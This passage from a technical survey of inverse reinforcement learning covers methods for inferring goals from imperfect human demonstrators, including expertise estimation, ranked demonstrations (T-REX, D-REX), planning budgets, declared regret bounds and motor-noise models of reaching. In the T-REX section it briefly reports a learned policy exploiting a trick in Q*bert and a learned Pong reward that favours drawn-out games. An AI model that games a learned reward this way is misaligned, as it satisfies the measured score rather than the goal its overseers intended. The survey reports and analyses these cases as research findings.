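This model has a version of the scale problem too. If the optimal policy always takes the better action, Ana's ρ is 0.46 and Ben's is 0.90. If the optimal policy takes it 95% of the time, Ana's ρ is 0.51 and Ben's is 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the optimal policy uniquely if it already knows which skills each state requires and those requirements overlap enough. Raising everybody's ρ in one state would then force changes in other states that do not fit the data. In practice the learner also has to estimate which skills each state requires, so the guarantee does not apply.

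The expertise model helps most when good demonstrators are rare. In one simulated test, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost at random in a small grid with obstacles, where the highest possible reward was 1. Plain behaviour cloning earned 0.18 and the expertise model earned 0.91. In another test, six people operated a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven mixes of their demonstrations, the expertise model averaged 66.4%, against 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. With all six people's data, the two methods tied at 78.0%.

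To check whether the estimates reflect actual skill, Beliaev and colleagues fitted the model to chess endgames from an online database and sorted the players into five groups by rating. Estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest fifth to 0.9329 for the strongest, but the top two groups differed by only 0.0001.

The result is a policy, with no account of what the players or operators wanted. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, infer a reward function instead. They describe it by a list of weights θ on features of the situation, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. Person i is noisily rational with their own β, but acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that person's deviation from the shared goal. The fitting goes round in a loop:

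1. Work out the policy that the current θ, εᵢ and βᵢ imply for each person, and how much of each feature it would collect.
2. Subtract this from what the person's demonstrations in fact collected.
3. Adjust θ by the sum of these differences over all the people, giving more weight to those with a higher β. Adjust each εᵢ by that person's own difference.
4. Raise βᵢ if the person did better, by the goal currently attributed to them, than the model predicted. Lower it if they did worse.

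The likelihood depends on person i only through the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). With N people and k features, the data can therefore determine at most N × k numbers, but the model has N × k + N + k parameters. For example, Ana and Ben could have β values of 1 and 3 and the same goal, θ = 1. The likelihood would be the same if both had β = 1, with θ = 2 and deviations of −1 and +1, in which case Ana would be as careful as Ben but care less. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but not that it is the only value that does, and they offer no guarantee of recovering it. They also point out that the likelihood allows the learner to set the shared reward to zero and give each person a separate goal.

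Their remedy is to penalise large deviations, which assumes that people's private errors are small and roughly cancel out. If every driver in the data overrates motorways, the explanation with the lowest penalty is that motorways are part of the goal.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested the method in a grid world over 121 combinations of noise and bias, where it did 30.3% better on average than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The simulated demonstrators in the grid world followed the same model that the learner was fitting, which is the most favourable case. In the Lunar Lander game, with demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, the method reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the β values and deviations. The researchers checked whether the inferred reward was right only in the grid world; elsewhere they measured how well the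 resulting policy performed.

### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

A person can often tell a good attempt from a bad one without being able to produce a good one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use this ability in a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to score states, so that the scores along a better demonstration add up to more. For each pair, the model gives the correct order the probability

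exp(total score of the better one) / (exp(total score of the better one) + exp(total score of the worse one)).

This is noisy rationality again, with β = 1, applied to the person's judgement rather than their actions. Any strict ranking excludes the reward function that scores everything zero. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that maximizes the learned reward.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using demonstrations from half-trained programs. The learned policy beat the best demonstration in seven. It scored 221 in Breakout against the best demonstration's 32, and 32,346 in Q*bert against 800. In Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. A high score does not show that the goal was inferred correctly. The reward learned for Q*bert tracked the real score poorly, and the policy had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In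 Pong the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner.

T-REX can work with imperfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it still worked with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Paid workers who watched the Atari demonstrations ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Old recordings usually come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduce D-REX, which generates one artificially. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behaviour, runs the clone with more and more random actions mixed in, and ranks the less noisy runs above the noisier ones. T-REX then learns a reward from that ranking, giving positive weight to features that become rarer as the noise grows. The method relies on the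 demonstrator doing better than chance and on added noise making performance worse.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > e + 2δ / (1 − γ).

Here δ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and e measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of the optimal policy. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.4, so the guarantee covers only demonstrators who fall well short of the optimum. The learner cannot check whether the guarantee applies because it does not have the true reward.

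In the two-dock example, whether a ranking leads to the right goal depends on where the ranking comes from. The person wants B but has the buttons mixed up, so they send the boat to A on 90% of trips. D-REX clones this behaviour and adds noise, and the share of trips to A falls towards 50%. It ranks the noisier runs lower, so it infers that A is the goal. With T-REX, the person can look at where each boat ended up and rank the trips to B above the trips to A. This ranking leads to the right goal because the person can make it without knowing what the buttons do.

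*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also objects that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, and that D-REX starts by treating all the demonstrations as equally good. Its own method infers different levels of expertise from the mixed data. The paper also notes that both T-REX and D-REX optimise a policy on a reward that stays fixed after training, which can go wrong when the policy reaches states that no demonstration covered.

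### Limited planning and thinking time

Using a single β per person treats every mistake as noise, but mistakes that come from not looking far enough ahead are systematic. Suppose a path to the left gives a reward of 1 at the next step and a path to the right gives a reward of 3 after four steps. Someone who looks only two steps ahead goes left every time, even if they make almost no errors when the results are immediate. Their immediate choices suggest a high β, but if the learner knows the rewards, their choice at the fork suggests a negative one. If the learner doesn't know the rewards, it will probably infer that the person has little interest in what lies to the right.

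*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) replaces β with a computational budget, such as how many positions ahead a person can look in a maze, and infers the budget and the reward function together. One illustration shows three routes through a maze with two goals. A planner with limited lookahead can take all three, although no single reward function would make an optimal planner do so.

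*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models the planning process itself. The simulated person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, with very short and very long searches both unlikely. They then follow the partial plan towards the most promising state found so far, and plan again when it ends or something unexpected happens. One bad plan can therefore cause several wrong steps in a row. If a person makes a short-sighted plan one time in ten and follows it for three steps into a dead end, the three wrong steps together have a probability of about 0.1. Noisy rationality would give them a probability of only 0.001 and favour the wrong goal, as in the earlier example of three wrong choices in a row.

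These models add unknowns, which make the goal harder to infer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. When the discount factors are unknown, more reward functions fit the behaviour. The paper presents two algorithms that learn the shared reward and a discount factor for each expert. In the fork above, a person who looks only two steps ahead and one who sees the 3 but does not want to wait for it would both go left. Showing them what lies at the end of the right-hand path would help only the first.

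People do not always plan to the same depth. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models each decision as a mixture of policies that pursue the same reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead, with weights that depend on the state. Each policy estimates the value of everything beyond its planning horizon from experience. The weights are only a proxy for how far ahead the person was actually thinking.

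### Declaring how bad each demonstrator can be

All the methods so far that estimate skill need a model of how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not. For each demonstrator k, someone specifies a number εₖ, the most regret that the person's policy can have under the true reward. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's regret is within their bound. These functions form the feasible reward set for the whole group.

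The bounds are meaningful only if rewards have a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state–action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state–action pair. A policy's return is then the sum of each pair's reward times its share, so every bound becomes a linear constraint that standard optimisation software can handle.

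In the docks example, let A be worth x and B worth 1 − x, and suppose the person presses left, towards A, on 90% of trips. If x is at least 1/2, their regret is 0.1 × (2x − 1), which never exceeds 0.1. If x is smaller, their regret is 0.9 × (1 − 2x). The declared bound decides what the learner may conclude:

| Declared bound on regret | Values of x that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 to 1 |
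| 0.9 | 0 to 1 (everything) |

With a regret bound of 0.1, the learner is almost certain that the person wants A, because the bound rules out the possibility that they have mixed up the buttons. Someone who wants B and has mixed up the buttons has a regret of 0.9. If we declare a bound of 0.1 for that person, the learner discards their true goal and keeps its opposite. This method takes skill as an input rather than inferring it.

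Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it alone. Kim and colleagues prove exactly when it shrinks: the new person's declared bound must be smaller than the largest regret they would have under some reward function still in the set. They also give a simpler sufficient condition,

ε < α / |Z|,

where |Z| is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the newcomer spends on other pairs. To see why, take the reward function that pays 1/|Z| for every pair already visited and nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, so it is in the set. The newcomer loses α/|Z| under it, and a smaller bound removes it. The condition is demanding. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.004.

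Two further theorems limit how wrong the remaining reward functions can be, assuming the declared bounds are correct. Both measure the error as the largest regret of the truly optimal policy under any reward function in the set.

The first applies when some demonstrator, or some weighted average of them, behaves almost optimally. The error is at most that average's distance from the optimal occupancy measure plus its averaged bound. For the person at the docks with a bound of 0.1, the distance from always pressing left is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.3. The actual error, at x = 0.44, is about 0.11.

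The second theorem does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. It asks that the demonstrators between them expose every badly wrong reward function. Take a reward function r̃ under which the optimal policy has a regret above δ. Suppose there is also a reward function r′ under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator k whose regret under r′ is within δ of their declared bound. Demonstrator k's regret under r̃ is the sum of three parts:

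1. the optimal policy's regret under r̃, which is more than δ;
2. the change in the optimal policy's lead over k between r′ and r̃, which the theorem requires to be positive;
3. k's regret under r′, which is at least εₖ − δ.

The total exceeds εₖ, so k's constraint removes r̃. If every such r̃ can be removed this way, the error is at most δ, and Kim and colleagues show that finitely many demonstrators can be enough. The third part shows why the bounds must be set carefully. A cautious, loose bound is too slack to remove anything, while a bound that is too tight may remove the true reward.

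Kim and colleagues also prove that two rival estimators can stay wrong on data for which the first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small error. One is a noisy-rational estimator that sets each β from the declared bound before fitting the reward. In their example with two actions, one good demonstrator almost always takes the right action and m bad demonstrators always take the wrong one. The estimator combines everyone's likelihood, so enough bad demonstrators outweigh the good one. By their formula, if the good demonstrator has β = 5 and the bad ones have β = 1, thirteen bad demonstrators make the estimator rate the wrong action at least 0.5 higher than the right one. In the feasible-set method, the bad demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, so their number does not matter.

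The proof does not cover estimators that fit β, but those can fail on the same data. Suppose one demonstrator is right 99% of the time and another is always wrong, both make the same number of choices, and β cannot be negative. If the learner takes the wrong action to be better, it fits the bad demonstrator perfectly and treats the good one as random, which gives each pair of choices, one from each demonstrator, a probability of 0.5. The correct reading gives a geometric average of about 0.47 per pair, so the learner prefers the wrong one. The feasible-set method avoids this because it is told which demonstrator is good.

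The counterexample to ranking has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The ranking places the first three demonstrators above the last but does not compare them with one another. Two of the three comparisons favour the second-best action, and T-REX gives it all the reward. Adding one of the missing comparisons, between the best demonstrator and either of the middle two, is enough to put the best action ahead.

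The experiments have simulated demonstrators who know part of a task. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew where some of the portals led and otherwise took the best route without them. Kim and colleagues measured the regret of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Number of demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Noisy-rational estimator |
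|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows k portals | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The second case is more interesting because no demonstrator is any good alone, yet the learner still pieces together the value of all twenty portals. The comparison is somewhat unequal, though. The noisy-rational estimator used β = 1 for everybody, so it could not give more weight to the better demonstrators in the first case. The feasible-set method used a bound of 0.1 for everybody, which is far too loose to meet the simple condition above in a grid of this size, so any shrinkage had to come through the exact condition.

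For the language-model experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They also gave the method a deliberately bad set of answers, with "unknown" for every tool, and it selected the reward that best separated the demonstrators' answers from these. They then tested whether the trained model scored a fully correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, and averaged 70.2%. The noisy-rational estimator averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

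Neither experiment involved people or tested what happens when a declared bound is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice. They suggest tuning the bounds, starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out tasks. That requires an independent way to score performance, which is often what the learner was meant to infer.

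### What each method needs to know

If every demonstrator makes the same mistake, methods that estimate skill by comparing demonstrators will count the mistake as skill. Ranking can correct this if the rankers can see the outcome and recognise the mistake. A declared bound can allow for the mistake, but only if whoever sets the bound already suspects it.

Bounds that are too strict do not produce an error, because a constant reward function gives everyone zero regret and so the feasible set is never empty. If one person at the docks presses left 90% of the time, another presses right 90% of the time, and both have a bound of 0.1, the values of x from 0.44 to 0.56 remain feasible, and the learner infers that neither dock matters much.

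| Method | What the learner must know or assume | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| One β per person | Everyone has the same goal; which of two actions is better | The ratio of two people's log-odds changes from one choice to another |
| Expertise with a policy (Beliaev and colleagues) | Who made each demonstration; errors are random | Estimated expertise disagrees with known ratings |
| Expertise with a reward (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | Who made each demonstration; private deviations are small and cancel out | The shared reward is close to zero, or repeated runs give different rewards |
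| T-REX | A mostly correct ranking | The learned reward does not track success on attempts outside the ranking |
| D-REX | The demonstrator beats chance, and noise makes things worse | Noisy runs of the clone succeed more often than clean ones |
| Planning depth or budget | How people search for plans | Near and distant choices require different rewards |
| Declared bounds (Kim and colleagues) | A correct and fairly tight limit on each person's regret | Conflicting bounds leave only nearly constant rewards; a single wrong bound may show nothing |

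## Separating the intended movement from motor error

A log of button presses does not distinguish a slip of the hand from a bad choice. A reaching movement contains more information because it leaves a whole path, and repeated reaches scatter in a regular way that researchers can measure. But people seem to know roughly how imprecise they are and to plan around it, so even the average of many reaches may not match the goal.

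The most important regularity is *signal-dependent noise*, meaning that the error in a movement grows with the strength of the motor command. A hard throw therefore scatters more than a gentle one. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, describe the growth as linear, so doubling the command doubles the standard deviation of the error. Uncertainty about a sensory stimulus also grows in proportion to its size (Weber's law). Motor noise depends on the strength of the command, whereas the errors in noisy rationality depend on what is at stake.

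### A reach that falls short on purpose

Suppose a person moves a cursor towards a target at distance d = 100 mm with a single push. They send a command u, and the cursor travels u on average, with a standard deviation of c × u. If c = 0.2, the scatter is 20% of the distance. If the person wants to keep the squared miss small, their expected loss is

(u − d)² + c²u².

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance. The loss is smallest at u = d / (1 + c²), or about 96 mm. The person aims about 4 mm short of the target they want to hit because a weaker push scatters less. With c = 0.5, they would aim at 80 mm.

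Now suppose that pushing is also tiring, which adds a cost of r × u². The best command becomes

u = d / (1 + r + c²).

Noise and effort enter this formula in the same way, so a learner that assumes the noise is constant will mistake the demonstrator's caution about noise for reluctance to exert effort. If the landings average 90 mm with a standard deviation of 18 mm, then c = 18/90 = 0.2. With the target at 100 mm, r is 100/90 − 1 − 0.04, or about 0.07. The learner that assumes constant noise leaves out c² and gets about 0.11, which is more than 50% too high.

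The learner's problem is harder if it doesn't know where the target is. A target at 93.6 mm with no effort cost would produce the same average and scatter as a target at 100 mm with an effort cost of 0.07, or one farther away with a higher effort cost.

### Aiming beside a penalty

The shift can be much larger when misses on one side are worse than misses on the other. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* gives the example of a penalty kick, in which an experienced player can aim near the post, where the goalkeeper is less likely to reach the ball. It recommends that a less accurate player aim closer to the centre, because too many of their shots at the corner would hit the post or go wide. The best place to aim therefore depends on the player's skill, even though both players want to score.

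A one-dimensional version can be solved by hand. A person taps a line on a screen. Landing between 0 and 10 mm earns 1, landing between −10 and 0 mm costs 5, and landing anywhere else earns nothing. The landings are normally distributed around the aim point μ with standard deviation σ, which here is the same wherever the person aims. The expected gain, as *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* defines it, is the gain f(x) of each landing point averaged over this distribution:

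G(μ) = ∫ f(x) N(x | μ, σ²) dx.

Suppose the person moves their aim very slightly to the right. Some landings that would have fallen just left of 0 now fall just right of it, and each of these is worth 6 more, because it earns 1 instead of costing 5. Some landings that would have fallen just inside 10 mm now fall just outside, and each of these is worth 1 less. At the best aim the two effects balance:

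6 exp(−μ² / 2σ²) = exp(−(10 − μ)² / 2σ²).

Taking logarithms gives μ = 5 + σ² ln 6 / 10. (This leaves out the far edge of the penalty zone, which the person almost never reaches.)

| σ | Best aim | Landings on the target at the best aim | Average gain when aiming at the middle | Average gain at the best aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 5.7 mm | 98% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 4 mm | 7.9 mm | 68% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
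| 6 mm | 11.4 mm | 38% | −0.39 | 0.24 |

The person with σ = 6 mm does best by aiming past the far edge of the target. They miss most of the time, but they would lose money if they aimed at the middle.

A learner that ignores motor error mistakes the average landing point for the centre of the target. With σ = 4 mm, it puts the centre at 7.9 mm, where a precise robot would still score. With σ = 6 mm, it puts the centre at 11.4 mm, where the robot would miss every time. The person's plan suited their own motor error, but a learner that had inferred the rewards could work out a different plan for the robot, which can safely aim at the middle.

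The calculation also runs backwards. If the learner knows σ and the edges of the two zones but not the size of the penalty k, it can replace 6 by 1 + k and solve for k from the average landing point m:

k = exp(10 (m − 5) / σ²) − 1.

For the person with σ = 4 mm, this returns the correct penalty of 5, but only because they know their own σ. If they wrongly think it is 2 mm, they aim at 5.7 mm, and the learner infers a penalty of about 0.6. Someone with a true σ of 2 mm who thinks it is 4 mm aims at 7.9 mm, and the learner infers a penalty of about 1,300.

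### How close people come to the best aim

Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested whether people aim like this by asking them to make rapid reaching movements to a touch screen that showed two partly overlapping circles. Touching the green circle earned a reward, and touching the red circle brought a penalty. The speed made the movements noisy, so people had to decide how far from the red circle to aim. Their choices were close to those that maximise expected gain. In a later experiment, the researchers altered the visual feedback about where the fingertip had landed, and people adjusted their aim appropriately.

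Several variants of the task gave similar results. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* placed the penalty circle above, below, left or right of the target, and the average landing point moved away from it in each case. Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012), in *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, paid people for touching a target and fined them for touching an obstacle on the way. People's movements agreed well with those of an ideal planner with the same noise. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, used a target whose value fell over time, so people had to choose how fast to move. The study could not distinguish 13 of its 16 participants from optimal planners.

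People may be unusually well suited to motor tasks. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2008) compares these tasks with equivalent economic ones, in which people often misrepresent the probabilities.

However, near-optimal winnings are weak evidence that people know their own σ. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* argues that the pointing studies are not particularly sensitive tests of this. In the worked example, a person with σ = 4 mm who believes it is 3.3 mm aims at 7 mm instead of 7.9 mm, and still earns 0.53 per tap, 96% of the best possible average. An experimenter who compared winnings would hardly notice the error, but a learner that inferred the penalty from the aim point would get 2.5 instead of 5.

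Participants in other experiments consistently departed from the best aim. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, children aged 6 to 11 aimed too close to the penalty circle. The gap between their aim and the best aim shrank with age and was larger in conditions that called for a larger shift in aim.

Adults also depart from the best plan when the reward rises towards an edge and then drops to nothing. In *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, people moved a pen towards a line 30 cm away and scored more the closer they came, but nothing if they crossed it. The researchers chose this rule because it can reveal whether people take too much or too little risk. The same problem arises with timing, as when a ski jumper has to take off as late as possible without overshooting the ramp. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*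 reports in its title that people plan such actions poorly when the gains are asymmetric.

Practice may not correct suboptimal motor planning. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) had people time an action under an asymmetric scoring rule for 2,250 trials over nine days. Their timing became less variable and their scores rose, but people who took too much or too little risk at the start continued to do so. Ota and colleagues conclude that people have a limited ability to calculate the best motor plan.

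A learner that assumes people aim optimally will infer that those who take risks care little about the penalty. This could be true of some of them, because the score is the experimenter's measure of success, and a person who enjoys the risk may be planning well for a goal the score leaves out. Aim points alone cannot distinguish this from poor planning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity between planners and rewards.

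Measuring σ is a smaller difficulty. The usual method takes the average landing point in a block of trials as the person's aim and the scatter around it as their noise. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* cites evidence that people correct their aim from one trial to the next. If they do, part of the scatter comes from deliberate changes in aim, and the learner overestimates the noise.

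### Inferring the costs of a reach

In the aiming example, each movement has one aim and one landing point. In a real reach, people see and feel their hand move and correct it along the way, so the learner has to reconstruct a long series of commands. Engineers call inferring the costs behind such movements *inverse optimal control*. It is the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, with costs in place of rewards.

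Schultheis and colleagues start from Emanuel Todorov's model of reaching. The hand has a position, a velocity and a force, and at each moment the person sends a command that changes them. The hand's response contains noise that grows with the command. The person perceives the hand imperfectly, so they estimate its state by combining what they sense with what they expected. Their next command is proportional to that estimate, by a factor that depends on the costs and the noise.

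The person has to infer where their hand is from noisy senses. The observer can see where the hand is, at least approximately, but has to infer what the person believed and was trying to achieve without a record of their sensations, estimates or motor commands.

The two problems interact because a movement that looks wrong to the observer may be correct given the person's estimate. If a hand that is already at the target keeps moving, the person may not know that it has arrived. The observer therefore needs a belief about the person's belief. Schultheis and colleagues compute the likelihood of a recorded reach as follows:

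1. Pick a candidate set of costs and solve the person's problem for them. Signal-dependent noise makes this harder, because the best way to estimate the hand's state now depends on the commands, and the best commands depend on the quality of the estimate. Todorov's method holds one fixed while it improves the other, and alternates until both settle.
2. Start with a normal distribution over the person's initial estimate.
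3. Predict the next state of the hand and the person's next estimate together. The exact prediction is not normal, because the noise multiplies a command that is itself uncertain, so replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance.
4. Note how probable the observed next state was under this prediction. This is one factor of the likelihood.
5. Use the observed state to update the distribution over the person's estimate, and return to step 3.

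Suppose that in each time step the person closes half the distance they believe remains, with 20% motor noise. The observer estimates that the person believes 10 mm remain, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and so predicts a movement of 5 mm. The variance of this prediction is the sum of (0.5 × 2)² = 1 from uncertainty about the person's belief and 0.2² × (5² + 1) = 1.04 from motor noise. If the hand then moves 6 mm, the observer includes the probability density of that movement, about 0.22 per millimetre, in the likelihood. The observer also raises its estimate of the believed distance to 11 mm, and the standard deviation falls to 1.4 mm. This update attributes about half of the extra millimetre to noise and half to the person's belief.

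After processing every reach, the program multiplies the factors and tries other costs until it finds those that make the recorded movements most probable.

### What the reaching experiments found

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches in which the hand had to stop at a target. The simulated person minimised the squared final distance from the target plus three penalties, for still moving at the end, for still exerting force at the end, and for the strength of the commands along the way. The method had to recover the weights of the three penalties from 100 reaches. These weights are expressed relative to the weight on accuracy, because the overall scale of the objective is arbitrary.

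The researchers measured the error of each weight on a logarithmic scale, so that a weight ten times too high counts as much as one ten times too low. The average error was 0.027, compared with 1.766 for a version of the method without signal-dependent noise. If the logarithms are natural, these figures correspond to typical errors of 3% and a factor of nearly 6.

A stronger alternative also kept the noise constant, but set it to the average strength of the noise in the simulated reaches. Its error was 0.702, or a factor of about 2. Schultheis and colleagues point out that nobody could calculate this average for real data without already knowing the answer. The model still failed because its noise had the right average size but the wrong timing, which made the paths vary too much early in the reach.

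When just the hand's position was recorded, the error rose only to 0.04 for the command weight, but to 0.11 for the velocity weight and 0.26 for the force weight. The paths predicted from the inferred weights were still close to the observed ones. Schultheis and colleagues suspect that different weights produce nearly the same positions. If so, better recordings would help more than a better algorithm.

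They also applied the method to position-only recordings from an earlier experiment, in which a rhesus monkey reached from the centre of a workspace to a target on the right. Reaches simulated with the inferred weights looked convincingly like the monkey's. This shows that the model can reproduce the movements, but the weights can't be checked because the monkey's true costs are unknown. In the position-only simulations, the paths matched better than the weights did, so the monkey's inferred weights may be less accurate than the simulated reaches suggest.

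Schultheis and colleagues supplied the arm's dynamics, the strength and form of the noise, and the target's position, and inferred only the cost weights. They justify this by saying that movement researchers often have quite accurate models of the dynamics and noise, and understand the costs least. In principle, the likelihood could also be used to fit the other quantities. The method also assumes that the person plans as well as their noise allows, using the correct dynamics and noise levels. The participants who stayed risk-seeking for nine days would violate that assumption, and their risk-seeking would affect the inferred costs.

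### When the noise is unknown as well

A learner watching an unfamiliar person rarely knows how noisy that person's movements are. Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, show when this matters. If the noise is constant, the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, noise changes the spread of the movements but not their average, so a learner can infer the costs from the average without knowing the noise level. With signal-dependent noise, the average depends on the noise too, because the formula for the person's commands adds a noise term to the effort cost, as c² was added to r in the single push.

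Karg and colleagues therefore estimate costs and noise together. Their program holds the noise level fixed and finds the costs that best fit the mean and variance of the movements, then holds those costs fixed and finds the best-fitting noise level, and repeats. They tested it on a simulated hand moving 10 cm sideways and 10 cm forward, using recordings of its position and velocity.

The inferred parameters accounted for at least 99.6% of the variation in every mean and variance of the movements except one, for which they accounted for 96.5%. The inferred strength of the signal-dependent motor noise was within 3% of the true value. But some of the cost weights were far off. The weight on sideways velocity at the end of the movement was nearly five times too high, the weights on force were off by 64%, and the weights on effort were off by 41%.

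A shortage of data cannot explain the errors in the inferred costs, because Karg and colleagues gave the program the exact mean and variance from the true model. Either quite different costs produce nearly the same movements, or the search stopped too early. In both cases, a close match between predicted and observed movements is poor evidence that the inferred costs are right. The inferred levels of sensory noise were even less accurate, and one was wrong by a factor of several hundred. Karg and colleagues explain that the person filters out most of this noise before it can affect their movements, so the movements contain little information about it.

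*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the work of Schultheis and colleagues to more realistic movements. When a person bends their shoulder and elbow, the hand's position is a non-linear function of the two angles, which the earlier method cannot handle. The extension replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation around each recorded movement. The model of the person can also include random choice, as in noisy rationality, alongside noise in the senses and muscles.

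The researchers inferred four quantities for each simulated person: the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the sensory noise. They compared the method with one based on noisy rationality, which has no model of imperfect perception. For each task they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 movements with each:

| Task | Median relative error, Straub and colleagues | Median relative error, noisy rationality |
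|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

An error of 0.11 means the estimate is typically 11% away from the true value. The noisy-rationality method estimated the noise badly even when the researchers gave it the true commands, so missing commands were not the main cause of its errors.

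These results look much better than those of Karg and colleagues, but they had the harder task of fitting 24 parameters at once, while Straub and colleagues fitted four. Straub and colleagues expect their method to struggle with many parameters, partly because several explanations would then fit the data equally well. They tested it only on simulated people who planned the way the method assumes, using the same kind of approximations, and not on recordings of real movements.

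### A detour in order to see

People sometimes move away from their goal to get information. Someone looking for a door in a dark room may first walk to the window to see where they are, and a learner may wrongly infer that the window was their goal.

Straub and colleagues simulated a person who has to reach a target in a room with a light. The person's sense of their own position gets worse the further they are from the light. They walk towards the light, then turn back to the target. The detour could come from poor sight away from the light, a preference for being near it, or both. The learner has to estimate the strength of each, as well as the position of the target.

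In 100 simulated walks, the person had no preference for the light. The method found the target, attributed the detour to poor sight and estimated the preference at close to zero. The noisy-rationality method also found the target, but it attributed the detour to a wish to be in that part of the room. This error would be easy to miss in the original room, where both explanations predict the same walk, but it would cause a robot with good sensors to make the same detour unnecessarily.

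The method could separate the two explanations because it contained a correct formula for how sight worsens with distance from the light. If the learner has to guess that formula, it becomes much harder to distinguish what a person expects from what they want. Better-chosen demonstrations can reduce this problem.

### Robots under human control

Many robot demonstrations come from people steering the robot, for example with a joystick. Most inverse methods assume that the learner knows the person's control signals. Straub and colleagues consider this assumption convenient in robotics but unrealistic for bodies, whose control signals are nerve and muscle activity. A steered robot is an intermediate case. Its log contains every command the operator entered, but it also records unintended hand movements, such as a tremor, as commands.

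To infer the intended action, a learner therefore needs two noise models, one for the step from the operator's intention to the joystick and one for the step from the joystick to the robot's motion. It can measure the noise in the second step by replaying recorded commands on the robot without an operator. It has to estimate the noise in the first step from repeated attempts at the same movement, but as noted earlier, operators may correct their aim between attempts and may misjudge their own precision.

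A new operator may also be wrong about how the robot responds. If the arm lags behind the joystick by half a second and the operator expects it to follow at once, they will push too far, see the arm overshoot, and overcorrect. The inverse methods in these experiments assume that the person plans with the real dynamics, so they would have to attribute the overshoot to noise or to the person's cost function.

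## Learning mistaken beliefs from tasks with known goals

When an operator overshoots with a lagging robot arm, they may have misjudged how the arm would respond, or they may have wanted it to end up where it did. If both the operator and the learner know where the arm should go, the learner can rule out the second explanation. The learner can therefore start with tasks whose goals are known and infer what beliefs about the arm's dynamics would make the person's actions sensible. It can then watch the person do a task of their own choosing and infer their goal, assuming their beliefs haven't changed.

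The first stage turns inverse reinforcement learning around: the learner knows the reward function and solves for the dynamics the person has in mind.

### Solving the two docks

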